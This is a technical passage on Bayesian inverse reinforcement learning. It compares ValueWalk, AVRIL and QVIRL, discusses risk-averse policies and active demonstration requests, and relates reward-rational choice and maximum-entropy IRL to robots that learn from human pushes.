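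For problems with continuous states, ValueWalk replaces the table of Q-values with a function that has adjustable parameters, and samples those parameters. It also has to approximate the average over next states. The crudest version uses the state that came next in the recording. Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with another method, AVRIL, on three standard simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took one to five minutes.

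### AVRIL and its single set of Q-values

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gained this speed by replacing sampling with variational inference. In their method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), the modeller picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and a computer adjusts the parameters to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Neural networks handle this kind of optimisation problem well.

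AVRIL trains two networks together. The first gives a mean and a variance for each reward, and the second gives a Q-value for each action. Training pushes the Q-values to predict the expert's actions and keeps the reward distribution near the prior. It also pushes the rewards implied by the Q-values to be probable under the reward distribution. A constant, λ, sets the weight of this last requirement.

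AVRIL's reward distribution is too narrow because its second network gives only one Q-value for each action. Many sets of Q-values could explain the same demonstrations, and each implies different rewards, but AVRIL ties the distribution to only one set.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (August 2026), showed how severe this can be on a 3 × 3 grid. With λ at 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where samples from the true posterior gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 shrank the uncertainty to almost nothing in nearly every state, while lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. Bajgar and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but Mandyam and colleagues, a separate group, also got poor posteriors from AVRIL, including a nearly flat one for a state whose true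 reward was zero.

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents AVRIL partly as a method for settings such as healthcare, where a machine can't safely experiment and has to learn from records alone. Chan and van der Schaar note that AVRIL can be seen as a way to learn a policy, with the implied reward serving to prevent overfitting. AVRIL does better when judged by the policy it learns. In the three control tasks, it came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, though ValueWalk needed fewer. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL's objective to language models.

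### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues proposed QVIRL, which combines ValueWalk's approach of starting from Q-values with AVRIL's speed. It uses variational inference to fit a joint distribution over the optimal Q-values, then uses the Bellman equation to derive the reward distribution.

The distribution has to be joint because the uncertainties in different Q-values are correlated. Choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values, so a demonstration may show that going round the rug is about 2 units better than crossing it but reveal little about how good either action is. Separate bell curves for the two actions could not represent this relationship. QVIRL's network therefore gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and pairs that lie close together have strongly correlated Q-values.

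Several of the remaining calculations have no exact solution. The Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several bell-curve variables does not follow a bell curve. QVIRL uses a 1961 method that takes the maximum of two actions' values at a time and replaces each result with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. It also uses an approximate formula for the Boltzmann probability of an action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. It trains on the logarithm of that average, whereas standard variational inference averages the logarithms, so even perfect training would not give exactly the standard variational answer.

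### Checking the posterior

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested these approximations on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. In each one, a simulated expert gave five demonstrations of length 5, choosing actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. ValueWalk then produced 5000 samples to serve as the reference posterior.

One test checked whether the methods were calibrated, meaning that their stated uncertainty matched the actual frequency of errors. A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the posterior probability, so if the posterior is right, the true reward should fall inside the interval about nine times in ten. The last row gives the returns of the policies that are optimal for each method's mean reward, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible one.

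| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from the reference reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from the reference action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return under the true reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | -22.2 |

AVRIL's policy did worse than random movement, even though the experimenters had tuned λ on ten other grids to bring its posterior as close as possible to the reference. They had also given it the transition probabilities, which the original version does not use.

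Good calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. A method that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also be right about 90% of the time, because the experimenters drew the true rewards from that prior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so for many states the correct posterior is probably close to the prior anyway. Distance from the reference posterior is therefore a more informative measure, and QVIRL did clearly better on it than AVRIL. QVIRL's advantage in predicting actions was much smaller.

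These results concern the accuracy of the computation, since the simulated experts followed the Boltzmann formula exactly and the methods were given the correct β. In a separate test with wrong values of β, QVIRL generally did better when β was set slightly too low, which treats the expert as less reliable than they are, than when it was set too high. With very few demonstrations, a β that was too low worked better than the correct value.

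### Learning from pixels

The same team then applied QVIRL to two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, using only the screen images. They describe this as the first Bayesian IRL from raw pixels. The experts were again simulated. They were networks already trained to play the games, and they chose their actions by the Boltzmann formula. Each method learned from 20 recorded games.

The main comparison was with IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the Q-values rather than a posterior. Behaviour cloning, the simplest baseline, trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly.

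| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL | -5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

QVIRL scored slightly below IQ-Learn in both games, but the gaps were small compared with the standard errors, so tracking uncertainty did not lower performance much. Behaviour cloning was nearly as good in Pong.

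QVIRL was much better than the other methods at predicting the expert's actions in games it had not seen, which suggests that it was less overconfident. Nobody has checked its reward posterior on Atari, however, because ValueWalk can't provide a reference at that scale. There is also reason to expect the posterior to be less reliable there than on a small grid, where Bayes' rule determines how much weight the prior gets relative to the demonstrations. With images, QVIRL can compare its posterior with the prior only on batches of examples, and the modeller has to choose the prior's weight. The width of the posterior depends partly on that choice.

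### Policies that allow for the worst

A posterior lets a machine avoid actions that would be very bad under some plausible reward function. One way is to maximise the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 10% level, a policy's CVaR is its average return over the reward functions under which it does worst, which together make up 10% of the posterior probability.

In the room with the rug, after the person has taken one detour, the probabilities are 0.62 for "protect the rug" and 0.19 for each of the other two candidates. The three options then compare as follows:

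| Option | Average value | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across (S) | -0.8 | -4 |
| Long way round (L) | 1.4 | -1 |
| Stay put (N) | 0 | 0 |

A machine that maximises the average takes the detour, but one that maximises CVaR stays put because there is still a 19% chance that the goal is worthless. It gives up an average gain of 1.4 units to avoid a possible loss of 1. After the person has made three detours, the probability that the goal is worthless falls to about 3%, and the machine that maximises CVaR takes the detour too.

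Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues give a similar example on a grid where only one tile has an unknown reward. The expert's single demonstration doesn't show whether that tile is safe to cross. Under the mean reward, the shortcut over the tile has a Q-value of 8.0, against 5.2 for the way round. When they replaced the tile's mean reward with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the way round became the better choice.

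Caution was less useful in the 100 random gridworlds. The experimenters compared each method's policy for the mean reward with its policy for CVaR, scoring both against ValueWalk's posterior as well as the true reward:

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
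| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | -22.2 | 5.4 | -86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's samples, the cautious policy did slightly better in the worst cases and slightly worse on average. With QVIRL, the average return fell by almost 17 points and the worst cases barely improved. QVIRL's approximation seems to be least accurate at the extremes of the posterior, which a cautious policy relies on. The paper states that caution lowered the average return for every method, but in its table AVRIL's figures rose on all three measures. AVRIL's ordinary policy performed so poorly that almost any change would have improved it.

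The policy that is optimal for the true reward scored only 64.0 on average over the posterior and -4.1 in the worst cases. It passes through states that the demonstrations never covered, where large negative rewards remain possible under the posterior. Given only the demonstrations, it is reasonable to avoid such states, even when they turn out to be harmless.

### Choosing which demonstration to request

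A machine can also use its uncertainty to decide what to ask. In active inverse reinforcement learning, it picks a starting state and the expert demonstrates what to do from there. One rule is to pick the state with the highest expected information gain about the reward:

gain(s₀) = H(r | data) - E[H(r | data, τ)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation averages over the trajectories τ that the expert might produce from s₀. In the rug example, seeing one detour leaves 1.34 bits of uncertainty. Watching the person in the same room again would remove 0.49 bits on average. Watching them in a room where something blocks the detour would remove only 0.34, because a person who stays put there might be protecting the rug or might not want the goal.

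Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a simpler rule, requesting demonstrations wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict, can prevent learning altogether. One of their gridworlds contains a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann expert picks among them at random and remains unpredictable however many demonstrations the machine receives. A machine following a rule that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, which adds up this unpredictability along a trajectory, can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever.

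Once a machine knows that one action is better than another, it may not need to know by how much. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore direct requests to the states where the machine's current policy might lose the most. For each state, their method, ActiveVaR, computes the policy's loss under many reward functions sampled from the posterior and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, as the value at risk. The machine asks about the state where this value is highest, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest value falls below a chosen threshold, which gives the user a meaningful criterion for when the machine has seen enough.

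In one of their examples, no policy starting on the right-hand side of a grid can avoid a blue feature. A rule based on unpredictable actions places its second request beside that feature. ActiveVaR's request is about a yellow feature instead, because the blue one is unavoidable. In random 8 × 8 gridworlds, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than either that rule or random requests. Brown and colleagues also tried it in a driving game with human demonstrations, though the humans were the researchers. As they gave more demonstrations, the requests moved towards rare situations that the earlier ones had missed.

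ActiveVaR can still request a demonstration from the wrong state. A policy may do badly from a given state because of a mistake many steps later, and a demonstration that starts nearer the mistake would be more informative. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues address this by using immediate regret, which is the value lost by taking the policy's action now and acting optimally afterwards. Their rule, PAC-EIG, sorts each pair of state and alternative action into one of three classes by how much the policy's choice loses: nothing, less than ε(1 - γ), or at least that much. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about these classes.

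The threshold comes from adding up the losses. A policy that loses less than ε(1 - γ) at every step loses less than

ε(1 - γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

in total. If the machine is at least 1 - δ sure that this holds in every state, its policy is "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 - δ, it comes within ε of the best possible return. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach this standard. They say that theirs is the first such guarantee for active learning from an expert who makes mistakes, but it assumes that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

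All these rules depend on a posterior that represents uncertainty accurately. When Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues used information gain to choose up to 30 demonstrations in random gridworlds, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after the first ten or so. In the spacecraft-landing task, QVIRL did much better with either information gain or ActiveVaR than with random requests.

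## Reward-rational choice, and where it departs from Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL needs recordings of somebody acting in a decision process, but people reveal what they want in many other ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of someone who switches a robot off in a panic. The robot should stop, but also infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. Such evidence can be deliberate, like an instruction, or "leaked", like shoes lined up by the door. Jeon and colleagues propose to treat all of it as a noisy choice from a set of options.

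### Choice sets and groundings

The modeller has to supply two things. The choice set C contains the options the person chose from. The grounding ψ maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. A grounding is necessary because reward functions score only behaviour. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward, but trajectories that stay off the water do. The value of an option is the expected reward of its trajectories:

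v(c) = E[r(τ)], with τ drawn from ψ(c)

Here r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory of fixed length. These values go into the Boltzmann formula, and the update by Bayes' rule is the same as before. Jeon and colleagues call a type of feedback a reward-rational choice if the formula can describe it, given some choice set and grounding. They work out the two ingredients for most of the feedback that earlier researchers had studied:

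| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Correction by pushing | Every change the person could have made to the robot's position | The robot's planned trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and the person's improved version | Itself |
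| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory |
| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | An equal chance of each trajectory consistent with the instruction |
| Written reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
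| Praise or blame | +1 or -1 | +1: what the robot did. -1: what the person expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | An equal chance of each past course of human behaviour that ends in that state |

A person making a comparison sees the options, whereas the modeller has to assume which options a demonstrator had. An assumed choice set lets the machine learn from far more alternatives than anyone could display, but Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference. In the room with the rug, suppose that a rope blocked the straight route (S) and the machine did not detect it. The person's real options were the detour (L) and staying put (N). The correct posterior after a detour is then 0.43 for "protect the rug", 0.43 for "rug does not matter" and 0.13 for "goal worthless". A machine that also counts S as an option arrives at 0.62,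 0.19 and 0.19. It overestimates the probability of "protect the rug" because it treats the detour as a choice to avoid a rug that the person could not have reached.

The choice set also determines which parts of the reward a choice is evidence about. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a rug and a goal. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal is evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration is evidence about both, because its choice set includes paths that never reach the goal.

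Jeon and colleagues had to modify the original methods slightly to fit the off switch, praise and blame, and the state of a room into the framework, and they do not claim that every type of feedback will fit. A bigger concern is that an inventive modeller could probably find some choice set and grounding for almost any behaviour, so the framework makes no predictions about people until the modeller has fixed both.

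### Choices as constraints

Jeon and colleagues use the limit of very large β, where the person always picks the best option, to replace the probabilities with constraints. If each option stands for a single trajectory, the machine keeps only the reward functions for which

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every option c′ in C

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality removes half the space of possible weights. In the room with the rug, one detour rules out every candidate except "protect the rug".

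A comparison gives one inequality, while a demonstration gives one for every trajectory the person might have taken instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference in a small simulated environment. Demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions when there were five pieces of feedback of each type, but comparisons ruled out more when feedback was unlimited. This is because a person can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, whereas optimal demonstrations only show that the best behaviour ranks above the rest.

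Constraints are easier to compute with than probabilities, but they bring back two problems: a single mistake eliminates the true reward function, and the all-zero reward satisfies every inequality.

### The maximum-entropy argument for Boltzmann choice

Luce's axiom and Thurstone's noisy impressions each lead to the Boltzmann formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it in another way, from how far a person falls short of the best option. Suppose that the modeller knows only that the person loses ε on average:

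Σ P(c) v(c) = v_max - ε

where v_max is the value of the best option. Many distributions satisfy this condition. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the one with the highest entropy, -Σ P(c) log P(c), because any other would build in information that the modeller does not have.

To find this distribution, attach a multiplier β to the condition above and another multiplier, μ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

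-log P(c) - 1 + β v(c) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(c) = exp(β v(c)) × exp(μ - 1)

The last factor is the same for every option. It must equal 1 / Σ exp(β v(c′)) for the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the Boltzmann formula. Since entropy is concave, this solution is its maximum under the constraints.

The derivation also ties β to ε, the average value the person loses by not always choosing the best option. Raising β increases the average value of the person's choices at a rate equal to the variance of v(c), so each ε corresponds to exactly one β unless all the options are equally good. As ε approaches zero, β goes to infinity. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and ε equals the best option's value minus the average value of all the options. A larger ε corresponds to a negative β.

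Jeon and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann choice is equivalent to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. This goes too far, because their condition fixes only the average value of the choices. Suppose a person wants to protect the rug and accepts any option worth at least 0. If they choose each acceptable option equally often, they take the detour half the time, stay put half the time and never cross the rug, which gives an average value of 1. A Boltzmann chooser with the same average crosses the rug 17% of the time.

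The argument also holds ε fixed, whereas Bayesian inference normally holds β fixed. Suppose a person loses 0.1 on average when choosing between two options. If the options differ by 1 unit, the person picks the worse one 10% of the time, and β is 2.2. If they differ by 10 units, the person picks the worse one 1% of the time, and β is 0.46. A machine that kept β at 2.2 would put the chance of the larger mistake at about 3 in ten billion. If the person did slip, the machine would infer with near certainty that they had wanted that outcome. The rug example avoids this problem because a β of 1 implies an average loss between 0.32 and 0.37 under all three candidates.

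Maximum entropy is therefore a reason to use the Boltzmann formula when the modeller knows only the average loss, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. A modeller who also knows, for example, that people tend to overlook distant consequences should build that into the distribution. The result also depends on how the modeller lists the options, so a second identical cup of coffee causes the same problem as it does for Luce's rule.

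### One choice per step or one choice per trajectory

Jeon and colleagues write that Bayesian IRL "exactly instantiates the formalism". Yet their main formula treats a demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories:

P(τ | r) = exp(β r(τ)) / Σ exp(β r(τ′))

Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a separate choice at each step, scored by the optimal Q-value. With the missing denominator restored, their likelihood is

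P(τ | r) = Π [exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))]

where the product runs over the steps of the demonstration and the sum over the actions available at each step. This matches a variant that Jeon and colleagues describe in a footnote, where each option stands for an action instead of a trajectory and its value is a Q-value. Bayesian IRL is an exact instance of that variant, applied once per step, but not of the formula they give for demonstrations.

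The two likelihoods often lead to nearly the same conclusion. In the rug example so far, the detour has been one choice among three trajectories. Suppose instead that the person first decides whether to move, and then which way to go. Under "protect the rug", moving has a Q-value of 2 and staying has 0, so the person moves with probability 0.88. They then choose the detour over the rug with probability 0.95. The probability of the detour is the product, 0.84, which matches the earlier value to two decimal places. The posterior is again 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19.

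The results differ when some actions leave more good options open than others. Suppose that a person chooses between two doors. Door A leads to a single path and door B leads to two. The machine considers two reward functions, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and β is 1:

| Candidate reward | Path behind A | Paths behind B |
|---|---|---|
| B is safe | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B has a hazard | 1 | 1 and -10 |

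The person goes through door A. If the machine models this as a choice between actions, both doors have a Q-value of 1 under both rewards, because Q* assumes that the person will take the best path afterwards. The probability of choosing A is therefore 0.5 under either reward, so the machine learns nothing about which reward the person has.

At the level of trajectories, the probability of A depends on how many good paths there are. If B is safe, the person chooses among three equally good paths:

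P(A | B is safe) = e / (e + e + e) = 0.33

If B has a hazard, only two good paths remain:

P(A | B has a hazard) = e / (e + e + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.50

The posterior is then 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.50) = 0.4 that B is safe and 0.6 that it has a hazard.

This shift comes almost entirely from counting paths. A person who sometimes makes mistakes also has a reason to stay away from a path worth -10, but its effect is far too small to explain the numbers. With β = 1, someone who went through door B would take the bad path about once in 60,000 times, which lowers the expected value of B by only 0.0002. Raising β doesn't remove the shift, because the good paths remain tied.

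Counting the two paths behind door B separately makes sense if they are different plans that a person might independently think of, because it is then reasonable to expect more people to go through B. If the paths differ only in which side of the corridor the person walks on, the trajectory model counts one plan twice.

The two models also need different data. Bayesian IRL can use isolated state-action pairs directly, while a trajectory-level model needs a complete trajectory or must sum the probabilities of all the ways a partial one might continue.

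### Credit for good luck

Choosing among trajectories raises a further problem when the environment is random, because a trajectory includes events the person did not control. Suppose a person can keep a coin, worth 1 to them, or spend it on a lottery ticket that wins a prize one time in a hundred. The prize is worth 5 under one candidate reward and 0 under the other, and a losing ticket is worth 0 under both. The candidates have equal prior probabilities, and β is again 1.

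If the options are the three possible trajectories, the model gives someone who values the prize a 98% chance of buying a winning ticket:

P(buy and win) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.98

The model treats winning as something the person can choose, although nobody can win more than 1% of the time. The machine therefore reaches opposite conclusions from the same purchase, depending on the result of the draw.

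The general formula of Jeon and colleagues allows a better treatment. The options can be "keep the coin" and "buy a ticket", with the second standing for a distribution that gives a 1% chance of the prize. If the prize is worth 5, the ticket has an expected value of 0.05, and the person buys it with probability 0.28. If the prize is worth nothing, the probability is 0.27. The chance of winning is the same under both rewards, so it cancels from the posterior:

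| What the machine sees | P(values the prize), options are trajectories | P(values the prize), options are distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Person buys a ticket and wins | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Person buys a ticket and loses | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The purchase is weak evidence in either case, because the ticket is a poor buy even for someone who wants the prize. Only the model with distributions reflects this.

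In longer tasks, the options would have to be whole policies, and inference would need to account for every policy that could have produced the observed trajectory. Bayesian IRL avoids this because Q* already averages over possible next states. Here, Bayesian IRL gives the same answer as the model with distributions.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a trajectory-level model of demonstrations twelve years before reward-rational choice. They describe each trajectory by its feature totals f(τ), such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns on a drive. They then look for a distribution over trajectories whose average feature totals match those in the demonstrations. Of the many distributions that do, they choose the one with the highest entropy:

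P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Σ exp(θ · f(τ′))

The derivation is the same as for Boltzmann choice, but with one multiplier for each feature. Jeon and colleagues start from a known reward and obtain β as the multiplier. Ziebart and colleagues start from known features and obtain the reward weights θ as the multipliers, which absorb β. Their result is the formula that Jeon and colleagues later gave for demonstrations.

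To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the demonstrated feature totals with those the model predicts. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. Listing every route would take too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the model predicts each road will be used. Once the totals match, a policy that follows the model earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator under any weighting of those features, including the true one.

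Unlike Bayesian IRL, this method returns a single set of weights. The same likelihood could be combined with a prior to give a posterior, as in reward-rational choice. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that methods descended from maximum-entropy IRL scaled to high-dimensional control tasks while Bayesian IRL was still largely confined to small problems.

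Ziebart and colleagues criticise the action-level likelihood for what they call label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences of data. In their example, three equally good paths lead from one place to another, and two of them share a first step. The action-level model gives each of those two a probability of 25% and the other path 50%, while their model gives all three the same probability. The action-level probabilities also change for the journey back, because the paths then branch in different places.

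Label bias can even make the worst path the most probable. Suppose door A leads to one path worth 1 and door B leads to three paths worth 1.2 each. With β = 1, the action-level model gives the path behind A a probability of 0.45 and each path behind B only 0.18. The trajectory-level model gives the path behind A 0.21 and each path behind B 0.26.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two likelihoods on human behaviour. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states and described routes by 22 features. After discarding trips that were too short, too roundabout or too noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips. They tested them on the other 7403, giving each model each trip's start and destination.

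| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Action-level, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | -7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | -6.85 |

The "cheapest route" row uses the action-level model's inferred weights but not its probabilities, so it shows that most of that model's small disadvantage in predicting routes came from the weights. The models differ more in log probability. On a typical trip, the maximum-entropy model gave the driver's route almost three times the probability that the action-level model did. This is good evidence for trajectory-level choice among taxi drivers, who often have a whole route in mind when they set off, but it may not apply to people who decide as they go. The test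 also involved no randomness in the outcomes of actions, since a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left.

For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies exp(θ · f(τ)) by the probability of the chance events along the trajectory. The model then no longer treats a win as something the person can choose, but it still overvalues gambles. This is because an action's probability depends on the average of the exponentiated rewards, which a rare large prize can dominate. If the lottery prize is worth 10, the ticket has an expected value of 0.1, yet the approximation predicts that the person will buy it 99% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, which is not true of the lottery.

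Gleave and Toyer explain the general problem in terms of entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the person's actions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Ziebart later proposed maximising causal entropy instead, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. The resulting policy uses "soft" Q-values:

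Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) - V_soft(s))

The only difference from the ordinary Q* is in the second line, where a logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum over actions. The sum gives a higher value to states with many good continuations. If both paths behind door B are worth 1, B has a soft value of log(e + e) ≈ 1.69, which gives door A a probability of 0.33, as in the trajectory-level model.

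This agreement is exact when the environment has no randomness and there is no discounting. The log probability of each action is then r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) - V_soft(s). Adding these up along a trajectory cancels all the soft values except the first, leaving the trajectory's total reward minus a constant. In a random environment, the expectation in the first line averages over luck, as Q* does. Maximum causal entropy therefore agrees with the trajectory-level model about the doors and with Bayesian IRL about the lottery:

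| Model | P(door A), B safe | P(door A), B has a hazard | P(buys ticket), prize worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Choice among trajectories | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Maximum entropy, 2008 approximation | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Recent work tends to mix the two levels. Larian and colleagues adopt reward-rational choice but score demonstrations one action at a time, using Q-values, while treating comparisons, corrections and the off switch as choices between trajectories. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, likewise use Q-values for demonstrations and total rewards for comparisons. Mixing the levels is a sensible way to handle randomness in demonstrations, but it gives β two different roles, determining how often the person makes a mistake at each step of a demonstration and how often they misjudge a whole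 trajectory in a comparison. A β estimated from one kind of feedback may therefore be wrong for the other, even for the same person.

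## A person who pushes the robot or switches it off

So far the person has crossed the room and the machine has watched. Now the machine is a robot that has to reach the goal itself, and the person reacts to what it does. Suppose the robot sets off straight across the rug (S) and the person pushes it onto the long way round (L). If the person could only leave the robot on S or push it onto L, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives:

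| Candidate reward | Prior | P(push to L \| r) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The first and third candidates remain equally probable because L is 3 units better than S under both. Both paths end at the goal, so the push, like a comparison between them, gives no information about the goal's value. The probability that the goal is worthless still rises from 0.33 to 0.44, but only because no candidate combines a worthless goal with an unimportant rug. If that fourth candidate were included and the prior were uniform, the probability would stay at one half.

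### From one push to a whole path

A push lasts a moment and moves a robot's arm a few centimetres, whereas reward functions score whole trajectories. Engineers have traditionally treated the push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

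Their starting point is close to Bayesian IRL: a push is more likely if it leads to a higher Q-value. Computing Q-values for every candidate reward while the arm is moving would take too long, so they work out which path the person seems to want:

τ_H = τ_R + μ A⁻¹ U

Here τ_R is the robot's planned path and τ_H is the path the push stands for. U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times, μ scales the bend, and the matrix A determines its shape.

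For example, suppose a path has five points with the two ends fixed, and a push moves the middle point sideways by 10 cm. If A penalises the squared change in displacement from each point to the next, moving only the middle point gives a penalty of 10² + 10² = 200. Displacing the five points by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm gives the lowest possible penalty, 4 × 5² = 100, so the robot treats the push as a request for that path. Bajcsy and colleagues base A on acceleration instead, which gives a rounder bend, but either shape is a guess about what the person meant.

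### Updating the weights

The next step is a trajectory-level Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort:

P(τ_H | τ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · f(τ_H) - λ‖τ_H - τ_R‖²)

As in maximum-entropy IRL, f(τ) lists the feature totals of a path and θ their weights. The denominator is an integral over all possible paths. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it by expanding the exponent around the planned path, which leaves

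P(τ_H | τ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ · [f(τ_H) - f(τ_R)] - λ‖τ_H - τ_R‖²)

They combine this with a bell-curve prior of variance α around an initial guess, θ₀, and look for the most probable weights. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives

Σ [f(τ_H) - f(τ_R)] - (θ - θ₀)/α = 0

where the sum runs over the pushes so far. Each new push therefore changes the estimate by a simple rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α [f(τ_H) - f(τ_R)]

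The robot then plans the rest of its path with the new weights. In the room, a push from S to L lowers the weight on crossing the rug by α, raises the weight on taking a detour by α, and does not change the weight on the goal.

This rule is fast enough to run during the task, but it differs from the Boltzmann update in two ways. First, the tenth identical push changes the weights as much as the first, whereas the Boltzmann update is small when a push was already likely. Replanning reduces this problem, since people stop pushing once the robot does what they want. Second, the rule drops the effort term because that term does not contain θ. Effort should affect the update, because someone who takes the trouble to push probably cares about the result. If pushing takes 1 unit of effort in the room, the exact probability of "rug does not matter" after a push is 0.06 instead of 0.12.

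### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. Ten people with technical backgrounds from the Berkeley community each worked with both a learning robot and one that used impedance control, in counterbalanced order. The robot began each of three tasks with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. Participants attempted each task twice with each robot.

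The experimenters had no way to measure people's own preferences, so they chose the correct objective themselves and showed participants the desired path. They asked participants to get the robot to follow that path with as little physical intervention as possible.

Learning reduced total force and time spent pushing in all three tasks, and brought the robot's path closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each measure). The survey used seven-point scales, on which higher scores are better in the first three rows:

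| Survey measure | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood the task | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
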